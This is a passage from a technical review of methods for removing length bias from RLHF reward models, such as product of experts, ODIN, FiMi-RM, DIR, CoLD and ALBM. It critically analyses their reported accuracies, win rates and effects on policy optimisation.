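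The correlations did not predict how much PPO would lengthen responses. Alpaca's ordinary reward model had the weakest correlation with length, yet its policy's responses grew by 176 characters on HH-RLHF, compared with 11 for BLOOMZ, whose reward model had the strongest correlation.

### Quality of the shorter responses

Shen and colleagues scored all the policies with five reward models and concluded that their product-of-experts method achieved higher rewards with shorter outputs. Their figures show shorter outputs but not consistently higher rewards. Across three policies, two sets of prompts and the five reward models, the method scored higher than ordinary PPO in 11 of 30 comparisons, and it scored lower in all ten comparisons for LLaMA. These lower scores aren't good evidence of worse responses, however, because the reward models may themselves give longer responses higher scores.

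Direct comparisons of responses are more informative. The table gives the win rate of the Alpaca policy trained with the product of experts, counting a tie as half a win. AlpacaFarm is an automated evaluation platform.

| Opponent | Human judges | AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response in HH-RLHF | 67.7% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Alpaca before PPO | 54.2% | 59.4% | 56.4% |
| Alpaca after ordinary PPO | 57.5% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

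A judge biased towards length would have favoured ordinary PPO, whose responses were longer on average, so such a bias can't explain the wins in the last row. This is the best evidence that the method improved the policy as well as shortening its answers.

Shen and colleagues say they used a limited number of samples in the human evaluation, but they don't give the number. If there were no ties, a win rate of 57.5% would need about 170 comparisons for its 95% margin of error to exclude 50%, and a win rate of 54.2% would need about 540.

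All three judges also gave the method a higher win rate against ordinary PPO than against the starting model. Shen and colleagues do not report how ordinary PPO did against the starting model, but if the preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model, it would have won only 47% to 48% of the time. If ordinary PPO did make the policy slightly worse, it was a weak baseline, and any change that kept the policy closer to the starting model might have beaten it too.

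### What the bias-only model had learned

Shen and colleagues report accuracies on HH-RLHF that cast doubt on whether the bias-only model had learned mainly length. The row labels below are the printed ones:

| BLOOMZ reward model | Main model | Bias-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 66.9% | – |
| w/o PoE | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| w/o Input Noise | 67.5% | 66.6% |

The labels must be wrong, because a reward model trained without the product of experts has no bias-only model, yet the second row lists an accuracy for one. The table also has no row for the complete method. It makes sense if "w/o" should be "with", so that the second row adds the product of experts and the third adds noise as well. This reading fits the caption, according to which both components improve accuracy.

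On that reading, the complete method raised the main model's accuracy by 0.6 points. The caption calls the improvement significant, but even with 8,000 test pairs, each accuracy would have a margin of error of about one point. Noise lowered the bias-only model's accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so the noise can't have destroyed much of the useful information in the text.

The bias-only model reached 66.6% accuracy, less than one point below the main model. It had probably learned much more than length, because always choosing the longer response would be right 56% to 63% of the time in the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined. Shen and colleagues don't report the accuracy of that rule on HH-RLHF, although calculating it only requires counting tokens. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a study of poisoned preference data, includes such a baseline on the same dataset.

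It is not clear, however, that this was the 560-million-parameter model. A separate experiment varied the size:

| Size of BLOOMZ | Bias-only model | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

The last row nearly matches the complete method in the previous table, which suggests that the 66.6% came from a bias-only model as large as the main one. Both models probably changed size together in the size experiment, as the accompanying text suggests, although the experiment's title implies that only the bias-only model did. If only the bias-only model changed, the recommended 560-million-parameter version reduced the main model's accuracy to 57.1%, ten points below ordinary training, and a stronger bias-only model left the main model more to learn, which seems unlikely. If both changed,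 neither table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter main model paired with a 560-million-parameter bias-only model, the combination described for the policy experiments.

A small bias-only model with 56.4% accuracy could be relying mostly on length. But its accuracy and the main model's differed by less than one point at every size. Two similar networks trained on the sum of their scores can each learn about half of the same reward, which may be what happened here. The main model would then rank responses much as an ordinary reward model does, with the same proportion of length bias and smaller score differences. However, Shen and colleagues found that their main model separated preferred from rejected responses more clearly than the ordinary one, which is evidence against an even split.

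### PPO on the bias-only model

Shen and colleagues also trained an Alpaca policy with the bias-only model as the only reward. Its responses averaged 684 characters on HH-RLHF and 713 on rm-static, compared with 689 and 721 for ordinary PPO. The bias-only model had therefore learned enough of the length preference to lengthen responses about as much as an ordinary reward model.

On rm-static, four of the five scoring models gave the policy trained with the bias-only model the highest average reward of any Alpaca policy. One of them gave it 2.85, compared with 2.56 for ordinary PPO. The two policies wrote responses of nearly the same average length, so the difference probably comes from some other property that both the bias-only model and these four scoring models reward.

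That property could be quality or another shallow cue, such as an agreeable tone. The policy scored 0.15 under the fifth scoring model, below Alpaca's 0.19 before PPO. On HH-RLHF, it scored highest under one model and lowest under two. Human judges could have helped settle whether the property was quality, but the reported win rates do not include this policy. If it was, the product of experts was discarding some quality along with the bias-only model.

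### Baselines without a language model

Shen and colleagues did not test replacing the 560-million-parameter language model with a scorer that receives only the token count. If the main model turned out equally good with that scorer, the language model, its noise and its learning rate would be unnecessary. If it turned out better, the language model had been capturing useful signal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* later used a length model with about 6,400 parameters, nearly 90,000 times fewer, but it doesn't combine the two models as a product of experts.

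Policy optimisation also needed a length-only baseline. In October 2023, the same month Shen and colleagues released their work, Singhal and colleagues showed that PPO could win about as many comparisons with a simple length target as with a learned reward. For a method that shortens responses, the natural baselines are a plain length penalty and a stronger KL penalty, each tuned to match the method's mean response length.

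In another experiment, Shen and colleagues used ordinary PPO on a summarisation task. The summaries had a mean length of 51 with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and 220 with no KL penalty, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time. A stronger KL penalty on the ordinary reward might have produced some of the same improvement on HH-RLHF without a second model.

### Later comparisons

No one appears to have published an independent replication with the original models and data, and later papers mostly cite the method without testing it. Bu and colleagues list it among approaches that reduce the accuracy of reward models, but they did not test it, and the original results show a small increase in accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that this method and similar ones typically lack rigorous guarantees that they mitigate bias. Lamparth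 and colleagues place it among the published methods closest to demonstrated success, but withhold full credit because the experiment did not measure whether other biases grew, reported no uncertainty estimates, and used two evaluation sets with a common origin.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* includes the product of experts as a baseline. The reward models in its length experiments use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the Skywork preference data. The table compares PPO policies trained against three of them: the public Skywork reward model (which has no length debiasing), the product of experts, and DIR (the paper's own method). In each cell, the first figure is for a Llama 3.1 policy that had already been through preference training, and the second is for a Llama 3 policy that had not.

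| Reward model | Average over nine benchmarks | MT-Bench win rate against the starting policy | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 63.3 / 56.9 | 51.3% / 49.4% | 13.2% / 3.9% |
| Product of experts | 63.1 / 57.9 | 51.3% / 48.8% | 11.4% / 3.3% |
| DIR | 66.2 / 59.3 | 56.9% / 56.3% | 19.7% / 5.5% |

The product of experts did no better overall than the reward model without debiasing. It raised the second policy's benchmark average by a point, but it lowered both policies' scores on length-controlled AlpacaEval, where a length-debiased reward should help most. Training took 55 minutes, compared with 50 for an ordinary reward model and more than an hour for each of the other debiasing methods.

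This comparison may not be a fair test of the original design. The paper describes the method as adding a second head to the reward model to predict a length score, not as training a separate network on preferences. If the baseline was built this way, it lacked the capacity limits meant to confine the bias-only model to length.

The Skywork data are also an awkward choice for this method. Counting the prompt, the preferred examples average 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707. A bias-only model trained on these labels may learn to favour shorter responses. If so, the product of experts would push the main model towards longer ones. Yet the ordinary reward model trained on these data already favoured longer responses on RM-Bench. A bias-only model fitted to preference labels cannot remove a length bias that doesn't come from those labels.

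## Forcing the two scores apart with correlation penalties

When a single loss trains both models, the preference labels do not determine which model learns the length bias. In the 2023 length experiment, Shen and colleagues relied on a small network, a higher learning rate and noise to make the auxiliary model learn it. A more direct method adds a term to the loss that rewards correlation between one score and length and penalises correlation between the other score and length. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely a plot of score against length follows a straight line.

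### ODIN: two outputs on one network

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put both scores on the same language model. They named the method after the Norse god who gave up an eye for wisdom, because the reward model gives up one of its outputs. The network turns a prompt and response into a vector of features, h, and two linear layers turn h into a main score and a length score:

m = Wₘ · h and b = W_b · h

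The ranking loss applies to their sum:

−log σ(Δm + Δb)

This is the product-of-experts loss. Because both layers use the same features, the sum equals (Wₘ + W_b) · h, which a single linear layer could also produce. The ranking loss alone would therefore train an ordinary reward model without determining how the score is divided between m and b.

The length term settles the division:

|ρ(m, length)| − ρ(b, length)

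ODIN's correlation penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when the main score has no linear relation to length and the length score increases linearly with length. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the ranking loss still sets the slope of the length score. At the minimum, ODIN is a product of experts with a linear length model as the bias-only part. The slope must be positive, so neither output can represent a linear preference for short answers, even if the labellers have one.

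Chen and colleagues estimate ρ from the 128 pairs in each training batch and calculate the length term separately for the preferred and rejected responses. Small batches make the estimate noisy. A score unrelated to length would still show an average |ρ| of about 0.07 in a sample of 128 and 0.20 in a sample of 16, and the penalty acts on this noise too. *RRM* (2024), which trained ODIN on a 9-billion-parameter model, fitted only 16 examples on each processor but used a total batch of 128 to keep the correlation stable.

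The orthogonality term, |Wₘ · W_b|, is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles. It is meant to make the network represent length and quality in separate directions, but orthogonal weight vectors can still produce correlated scores. Suppose h has two features, and m is the first and b is the second. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but if the features have a correlation of 0.8 across responses, so do the scores.

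Setting Wₘ to zero is an unwanted way to satisfy both penalties. The main score is then constant, so it has no relation to length, and the length output could do all the ranking. Chen and colleagues prevent this with weight normalisation, which writes each weight vector as a size times a direction, W = g · v / ‖v‖. Wₘ cannot shrink to zero as long as g stays away from zero.

The full loss is the sum of the ranking loss, the two length terms and the orthogonality term, each with a weight of 1. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length output and use m alone as the reward.

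### Accuracy on long and short winners

Chen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The preferred response was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred |
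|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality term | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, and two rank correlations also fell close to zero. Overall accuracy dropped by less than a point, even though the reward model could no longer make full use of a cue that was right 66% of the time.

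The last two columns changed much less than the correlation. They imply that the ordinary reward model chose the longer response in about 78% of pairs (0.66 × 86.8% + 0.34 × 60.7%) and that ODIN's main output did so in about 73%. ODIN's main output therefore still chose the longer response more often than the labellers did, even though its correlation with length was almost zero.

### Correlation across prompts

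One possible explanation is that the penalty compares responses to different prompts. A batch contains few responses to the same prompt, so ρ mostly measures whether prompts with long answers receive high scores. But the ranking loss and the policy depend only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

Suppose half the prompts ask for brief answers of 100 or 200 words, and the other half ask for detailed answers of 300 or 400 words. All four lengths are equally common among both the preferred and the rejected responses. A main model could give these scores:

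| | Brief, 100 words | Brief, 200 words | Detailed, 300 words | Detailed, 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Although the correlation between score and length is exactly zero, an extra 100 words raises the score by 1 on every prompt. With β = 0.1, the policy becomes about 22,000 times as likely to write the longer of two equally good answers that differ by 100 words. The model cancels the correlation by lowering all its scores on the detailed prompts, which changes neither its rankings within each prompt nor the policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe this mismatch in general terms and propose a centred measure of linear dependence that such shifts do not affect.

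Developers could instead penalise the correlation between the main model's score difference and the difference in length. Constants for each prompt would then cancel, but the penalty could overcorrect. In the earlier worked example, the labellers' log-odds were Q + 0.5L, where Q shows which response is better and L shows which is longer. If the better response is longer in 75% of pairs, Q has a correlation of 0.5 with L, so the penalty would apply even to the ideal main model, which learns Q alone. To reach zero correlation, the main model would have to learn Q − 0.5L, while the length output learns 1.0L.

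| Better response is longer | Main model's length coefficient, two-stage product of experts | Main model's length coefficient, zero correlation within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| 56% | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| 75% | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| 90% | −0.73 | −0.80 |

Zero correlation is the right target only when quality and length are unrelated. Even a small penalty weight still has its full effect at the optimum, as does the small extra loss in joint training.

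### Policies trained with ODIN

Shen and colleagues had not tested their method against a tuned length penalty or KL penalty, but Chen and colleagues did run such baselines. They trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that needs no value network, and varied the KL coefficient, the learning rate and other settings. The baselines also used reward clipping and length penalties, and had a larger compute budget than ODIN. A larger KL coefficient limited the growth in length but also kept the policy closer to its starting point and lowered its win score.

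GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with those of the starting model, Vicuna-7B. The win score was 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Chen and colleagues plotted win score against mean response length and took the best policies at each length, known as the Pareto front. This makes the comparison fairer, because a policy can't gain an advantage just by exploiting GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

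With both algorithms, ODIN's front was higher than the baseline's wherever mean length was at least 210 tokens. Vicuna-7B's own answers averaged 220 tokens, and Chen and colleagues suggest that policies averaging fewer than 210 tokens may be producing worse answers. ODIN also beat a length penalty when the other training settings were the same.

Eight college students then compared ODIN policies with policies trained on an ordinary reward and a length penalty. Each comparison used 60 prompts and two policies whose responses had similar mean lengths, between 230 and 260 tokens. The students preferred ODIN in every comparison, by the widest margin when the responses were longest. The margin of error is wide with 60 prompts, but a preference for longer or shorter answers is unlikely to explain the result because the lengths were matched.

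Policies trained with ODIN and with the ordinary reward scored almost the same on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The ODIN policies scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

### Zero correlation with a curved dependence

Pearson correlation is also weak when the effect of length is not linear. Suppose a reward model's length bias grows steadily up to 100 tokens and then levels off. Four equally good responses to the same prompt have lengths of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens. The best straight line through their scores rises by 0.003 per token, and subtracting it brings the correlation to zero.

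| Length in tokens | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from length bias | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score after subtracting the line | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The corrected score still depends entirely on length, rising from 50 to 100 tokens and falling beyond that. With β = 0.1, a policy becomes about 33 times as likely to write the 100-token response as the 50-token response, and about 20 times as likely to write the 100-token response as the 200-token response. The linear correction removed only part of the bias among short responses and created an opposite bias among long ones.

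This problem does not arise with a cue that is either present or absent, such as bold text. A straight line fits two values exactly, so zero correlation means responses with and without the cue have the same average score. The available evidence on formatting fits this. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports a test where a small share of training pairs wrongly rewarded bold text or lists. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. A Pearson penalty cut these rates to 50.5% and 53.0%.

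### FiMi-RM: fitting the curve first

FiMi-RM, introduced in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, uses a small network to learn the shape of the length bias, then penalises correlation with that shape. Training has three stages.

In the warm-up stage, the developers train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire a length bias. They then freeze it and train a network of about 6,400 parameters, f, whose only input is the length of the response. The network converts the length into 32 sine and cosine values and passes them through two small blocks of layers. Its loss is

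−|ρ(r, f(length))|

where r is the reward model's score. The loss is lowest when f follows the reward model's scores as closely as any function of length can.

In the last stage, the two models take turns, with eight steps for the small network and then eight for the reward model. The reward model's loss is

−log σ(Δr) + |ρ(r, f(length))|

The correlation is still linear, but now between the reward and a flexible curve, f. In the four-response example, f would learn the hump that remains after the straight line is removed, and the penalty would then act on the hump. If this process ran to completion, no function of length would correlate with the reward. But the penalty still compares responses to different prompts, so a reward model could again satisfy it partly by shifting all its scores for a prompt.

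FiMi-RM is not a product of experts, because its ranking loss does not include f. The reward model has to predict the labels alone while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. Its ranking loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566 during the last stage, which the developers attribute to removing the length shortcut that had made the labels easier to predict.

The developers trained on rm-static, one of the datasets that Shen and colleagues used. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped slightly.

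They also trained ODIN on the same data. In each cell below, the first figure is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma2-9B. To calculate the win rates, they generated eight responses to each AlpacaEval instruction, kept the one with the highest reward, and compared it with the answer from the model before preference training.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Mean tokens |
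|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 / 66.4 | 80.7 / 80.9 | 56.9 / 47.6 | 68.3 / 62.9 | 148 / 179 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 / 67.3 | 79.8 / 79.4 | 59.0 / 51.8 | 69.2 / 62.7 | 144 / 158 |
| ODIN | 70.1 / 67.8 | 78.6 / 76.8 | 59.5 / 56.7 | 71.4 / 63.5 | 115 / 168 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 / 67.3 | 73.6 / 69.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 | 72.6 / 66.7 | 125 / 123 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN added less than 3 points of accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was shorter, and FiMi-RM added nearly 9. Labellers preferred the longer response in 58% of pairs. By the same calculation as before, the ordinary reward model chose the longer response about 65% of the time, ODIN 63% and FiMi-RM 57%. FiMi-RM therefore chose longer responses about as often as the labellers did. It may still be biased, because the labellers may be biased too. The developers question whether the ideal correlation with length is zero, since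 people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones.

The advantage carried over to policy training. When the reward models relabelled 8,000 pairs for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate was 58.6% with the ordinary reward model (mean response length 254 tokens), 58.9% with ODIN (244 tokens) and 62.2% with FiMi-RM (174 tokens). With GRPO, FiMi-RM raised the win rate from 58.8% to 67.4% and shortened responses from 1,285 to 999 characters, but that test did not include ODIN.

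The curved fit's contribution is less clear. Replacing f with a straight line and keeping everything else the same gave a win rate of 71.7% in the best-of-eight test, compared with 72.6% for the full method and 68.3% for the ordinary reward model. The linear version achieved about four fifths of the gain, and the remaining difference of 0.9 points on 805 instructions could easily be chance. A polynomial did worse than no debiasing, at 67.1%. Skipping the small network's updates in the last stage gave 71.2%, and training everything together from the start gave 71.5%.

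Despite its extra network, FiMi-RM trained faster than the ordinary reward model, taking 32 minutes per pass through the data instead of 43, because the steps that update only f take little compute. However, the reward model does not learn from the data in those steps. It was updated in about 590 of 938 steps, so it learned from fewer preference pairs than the models it was compared with.

### Predicting which response is longer

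*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* replaces correlation with mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. Its method, DIR, trains a small classifier to predict which of two responses is longer, using the difference between the reward model's internal features for them. The reward model then learns features that make the classifier's predictions less informative.

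Because the classifier works on differences within a pair, any value shared by both responses to a prompt cancels out. It predicts only which response is longer, so it treats a ten-word gap the same as a five-hundred-word gap. On RM-Bench, DIR reduced the correlation between score and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, although this was the lowest figure among the methods compared. In the formatting test, DIR brought the preference for bold text and lists to 51.2% and 52.0% respectively, compared with 50.5% and 53.0% for the simpler Pearson penalty. The more general measure therefore made no clear difference for a cue that is either present or absent.

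### CoLD: a bias estimator for reasoning steps

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied correlation penalties to process reward models. These models score each step of a solution, in this case to a mathematics problem, and learn from labels that mark individual steps as correct or incorrect. Zheng and colleagues lengthened steps by duplicating them or having a language model rewrite them more wordily. The reward model tended to give the longer versions higher scores, even though 95.3% of the 300 lengthened steps checked manually had kept their meaning.

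CoLD trains a 0.5-billion-parameter bias estimator alongside a 7-billion-parameter step scorer. Like the method of Shen and colleagues, it adds noise to the estimator's input, but does so by randomly shifting each token's number in the model's vocabulary by up to five places. Neighbouring numbers usually belong to unrelated tokens, and only about one token in ten stays the same, so the noise scrambles the wording but preserves the token count. Removing the noise lowered accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 49.2% to 47.2%, which suggests that the estimator then learned something about correctness.

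Let r be the step scorer's output, between 0 and 1, and b the bias estimator's output. The training loss is

cross-entropy between σ(r · σ(b)) and the label + 0.1 · ρ(r, length)² − 0.5 · ρ(b, length)²

The first correlation term pushes the step scorer's output away from correlating with length, and the second pushes the estimator's output towards it. The cross-entropy term multiplies two probabilities, as a product of experts does, but doesn't renormalise the result. If r is 0.7 and σ(b) is a neutral 0.5, a product of experts would return 0.7, while CoLD's product is 0.35. The outer sigmoid then maps that product into the range from 0.5 to 0.73. Taken literally, the formula can never give a step less than a 50% chance of being correct, although training can still push correct steps' scores above those of incorrect ones.

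Unlike ODIN and FiMi-RM, CoLD keeps the bias estimator after training. The final score of a step is

r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · length = σ(b) · (r − c) − α · length

The right-hand form shows that the effect of the bias estimate depends on c. Zheng and colleagues found that c = 1.1 generally worked well. A higher bias estimate then always lowers the score, because r is always below 1.1. For solutions by one language model, however, the best value was 0.7. At that value, a higher bias estimate raises the score of any step with r above 0.7, so the correction rewards the cue on the steps that the scorer rates most highly.

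Zheng and colleagues tested the method by using the reward model to select one of 16 solutions to each problem, ranking solutions by the score of their lowest-scoring step. The table shows the accuracy and mean length of the selected solutions, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, for solutions generated by three language models. The product of experts is adapted from Shen and colleagues' method.

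| Step scorer | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% / 440 | 48.2% / 445 | 44.8% / 350 |
| Length penalty | 58.2% / 398 | 48.4% / 381 | 44.7% / 328 |
| Product of experts | 59.2% / 369 | 46.3% / 391 | 43.9% / 320 |
| CoLD | 61.5% / 258 | 49.3% / 308 | 45.9% / 276 |

CoLD was the most accurate for all three, beating the ordinary scorer by one to four points. The gains held for stronger models. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4% for solutions by Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for solutions by DeepSeek-V3.1.

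The reductions in length are partly due to the test's design. Half of the 16 solutions were lengthened copies of the other half, so a scorer could choose much shorter solutions just by preferring the originals. Most of the shortening also came from the plain length penalty, α · length. On MATH500 with Llama-3-70B, the jointly trained estimator without the penalty reduced mean length from 556 to 495 and raised accuracy from 44.8% to 48.2%. Adding the penalty reduced length to 313 but raised accuracy by only one more point. An estimator trained separately from the step scorer, also without the penalty, left accuracy at 44.8%, so joint training seems to account for most of the improvement in accuracy.

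The penalty also has to be small. The reported results use α = 0.0001, which lowers a step's score by 0.01 for every 100 tokens. At α = 0.01, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 42.4%, below the ordinary scorer's.

### How the designs differ from a product of experts

| Method | What the bias-only part learns to predict | Network | Part in the training prediction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage product of experts | Preference labels | Separate | Added to the main score | Discarded |
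| ODIN | Preference labels jointly with the main score, and length | Shared, with its own output layer | Added to the main score | Discarded |
| FiMi-RM | The reward model's scores | Separate, 6,400 parameters | None | Discarded |
| CoLD | Correctness labels jointly with the main score, and length | Separate, half a billion parameters | Multiplied by the main score | Kept and subtracted |

ODIN needs little extra compute because its shared network means it adds only one linear layer. But the length term trains the shared features to represent length clearly, so that the length output can track it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had blocked the bias-only model's gradient to avoid this problem. When developers discard ODIN's length output, the features still contain information about length, and only the correlation penalty and the orthogonality term keep the main output from using it.

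FiMi-RM avoids this by keeping its small network separate, and its bias-only part can capture only length. But because that network learns from the reward model's scores, its bias estimate will include any legitimate link between length and quality that the reward model has learned. A length-only model fitted to labels has the same fault. CoLD's estimator processes text, so it needs the noise to stay close to length, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may still capture some meaning.

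Chen and colleagues contrast ODIN with the product of experts but don't test the two against each other. The closest comparisons use the method of Bu and colleagues, which also penalises Pearson correlation but keeps a length reward that depends on the prompt. In the PPO experiments reported with DIR, Bu and colleagues' method performed about as well as the product of experts, with an average benchmark score 0.8 points higher for one policy and 0.1 points lower for the other. In the CoLD experiments, it was 1.6 to 3.0 points less accurate than the product of experts for solutions by all three language models, and it chose longer solutions. Neither method was designed to score individual reasoning steps, so the PPO result is more relevant to ordinary reward models.

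## Dropping the bias-only model before policy optimisation

After training, developers drop the bias-only scorer and use only the main model to score the policy's responses. They delete a separate network in a two-stage product of experts and ignore an output layer in ODIN. Scoring then takes as much compute as with an ordinary reward model. Developers lose everything the bias-only model contributed to predicting the labels, including any information about genuine quality.

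In the earlier worked example, the labellers' log-odds were Q + 0.5L, where Q is quality and L is length. The length-only model learned 0.88L, which left Q − 0.38L for the main model. Dropping the length-only model therefore removes the 0.5L of length bias, as intended, but also another 0.38L that reflected quality. This loss is easy to state because the length-only model has one coefficient. When the bias-only model is a language model, as in the 2023 length experiment, developers can't simply read off the loss.

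### The effect on the optimal policy

For two responses to the same prompt, the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

If developers kept both models, the reward would be m + b, and the exponential would split into one factor for each model. Dropping the bias-only model removes its factor. The table shows the result for two equally good answers of different lengths, with β = 0.2.

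| Reward | Longer answer's score minus shorter answer's | Odds of the longer answer, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0.50 | 12 times |
| Bias-only model | 0.88 | about 80 times |
| Main model | −0.38 | 0.15 times |
| Quality alone | 0 | unchanged |

If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer, a policy trained on both models would write the longer one 92% of the time, compared with 13% for a policy trained on the main model alone.

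The leftover coefficient also distorts choices between good and bad answers. A reward for quality alone would multiply the odds of the better answer by 148. The main model multiplies them by about 22 when the better answer is longer and by about 1,000 when it is shorter.

The size of the effect depends heavily on β. The same coefficient of −0.38 reduces the odds of the longer answer to 0.68 times their reference value at β = 1, and to about 0.0005 times that value at β = 0.05.

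Real policies choose among many lengths. Lamparth and colleagues work out the optimum for a reference distribution that is Gaussian and a reward that is linear in each feature. For length alone, the optimal policy keeps the same spread of lengths and shifts the mean by

coefficient × variance of length / β

Suppose the reference model's responses have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the main model subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every 100 tokens. At β = 0.2, the mean response length falls by 12.5 tokens, or by 50 if the standard deviation is 100 tokens. A small leftover penalty therefore shortens responses most on prompts that allow both very short and very long answers.

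### The scale of the remaining reward

Dropping the bias-only term also changes the spread of the scores. Across the pairs in the worked example, the standard deviation of the score difference is 1.32 for the combined model and 0.87 for the main model alone. Because β sets the trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model, a smaller spread leaves the policy with less to gain from drifting.

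Lamparth and colleagues express this as a change in the effective β. Stretching the main model's scores to their original spread would multiply them by 1.32 / 0.87 = 1.51. Training on the unstretched scores at β = 0.2 gives the same policy as training on the stretched scores at β = 0.30. In the Gaussian case, the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference model is the variance of the reward divided by 2β², so the loss of spread in the worked example would cut the divergence by 56%.

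A comparison at a fixed β therefore mixes two effects. The policy may write shorter responses because the reward favours length less, or because the whole reward is weaker and the policy stays closer to its starting point. Varying β and comparing policies at the same divergence would separate the two.

The spread can also grow. If the better response were the longer one in only 25% of pairs, the labellers' length bias would partly cancel their preference for quality. The standard deviation of the score difference would then be 0.87 for the ordinary model and 1 for a perfectly corrected one. At the same β, the policy would drift further with the corrected model.

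Many PPO implementations standardise rewards within each batch, which divides them by their standard deviation. This offsets the loss of scale but also magnifies the remaining length term. Multiplying the main model's scores by 1.51 changes the length coefficient from −0.38 to −0.58, and at β = 0.2 the odds of the longer answer fall to 0.06 of their reference value instead of 0.15. The divisor also changes during training because it depends on the policy's current responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of rewards during training when comparing debiasing methods.

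*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* notes that the size of a reward isn't comparable across reward models. Its best-of-eight test and its relabelling of pairs for DPO depend only on which response scores higher, so differences in scale can't explain FiMi-RM's gains there.

### When a preference for length is legitimate

Developers who discard the whole length term assume that labellers were wrong to favour longer answers. Researchers disagree about this. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* treats length as unrelated to quality, but also observes that annotators are told to choose the more informative response, which is usually longer. FiMi-RM's developers also doubt that a reward should be uncorrelated with length.

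Because of this disagreement, researchers interpret the same kind of result differently. FiMi-RM was less accurate than an ordinary reward model on pairs where labellers preferred the longer response. Its developers argue that this doesn't mean its judgement is worse, since a model that only compared lengths would get all of those pairs right. Bu and colleagues found the same kind of drop with ODIN and called it overcorrection. Accuracy on the labels can't show which interpretation is right, because a label doesn't record whether the annotator valued the extra content or just the extra length.

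Fein and colleagues use a narrower standard, under which length should make no difference when correctness is the same. This works for school mathematics, where a verbose answer and a concise one can contain the same solution, but it is harder to apply to essays, where length and content change together.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. Developers may subtract too much of a cue that deserves no reward, or they may subtract a cue that contributes to quality, as length does when it makes an answer more complete. The worked example has the first problem. Its developers could fix it by adding 43% of the length-only score back to the main model's score, since −0.38 + 0.43 × 0.88 is about zero, but to find that percentage they would again need to know the true length bias.

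A single percentage also can't suit every prompt. In the example with essays and yes-or-no questions, adding the whole length score back removes the penalty on long yes-or-no answers but raises the main model's length coefficient for essays from 0.59 to 1.10.

### ALBM: returning length according to the prompt

Bu and colleagues keep the length score and let the prompt decide how much it counts. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), puts three outputs on one language model: a quality score q, a length score l, and a prompt analyser p that takes only the prompt. The final reward is

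r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y)

The main ranking loss applies to this combined reward. Two more ranking losses train q and l to each predict the labels on their own, and ODIN's correlation and orthogonality terms keep q and l distinct. The printed ranking loss has a misplaced bracket that leaves the rejected response's score outside the sigmoid. The intended loss is presumably the usual −log σ of the difference between the two responses' combined rewards.

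The formula resembles a learned-mixin with a gate that depends only on the prompt, but ALBM retains the gated term after training. The policy therefore optimises the same sum that the main loss fitted to the labels. This prevents the overcorrection in the worked example, which came from discarding part of a correct sum. Keeping the term also weakens the debiasing, because if labellers favour padding on some type of prompt, the combined reward fits their labels best when p returns that preference in full.

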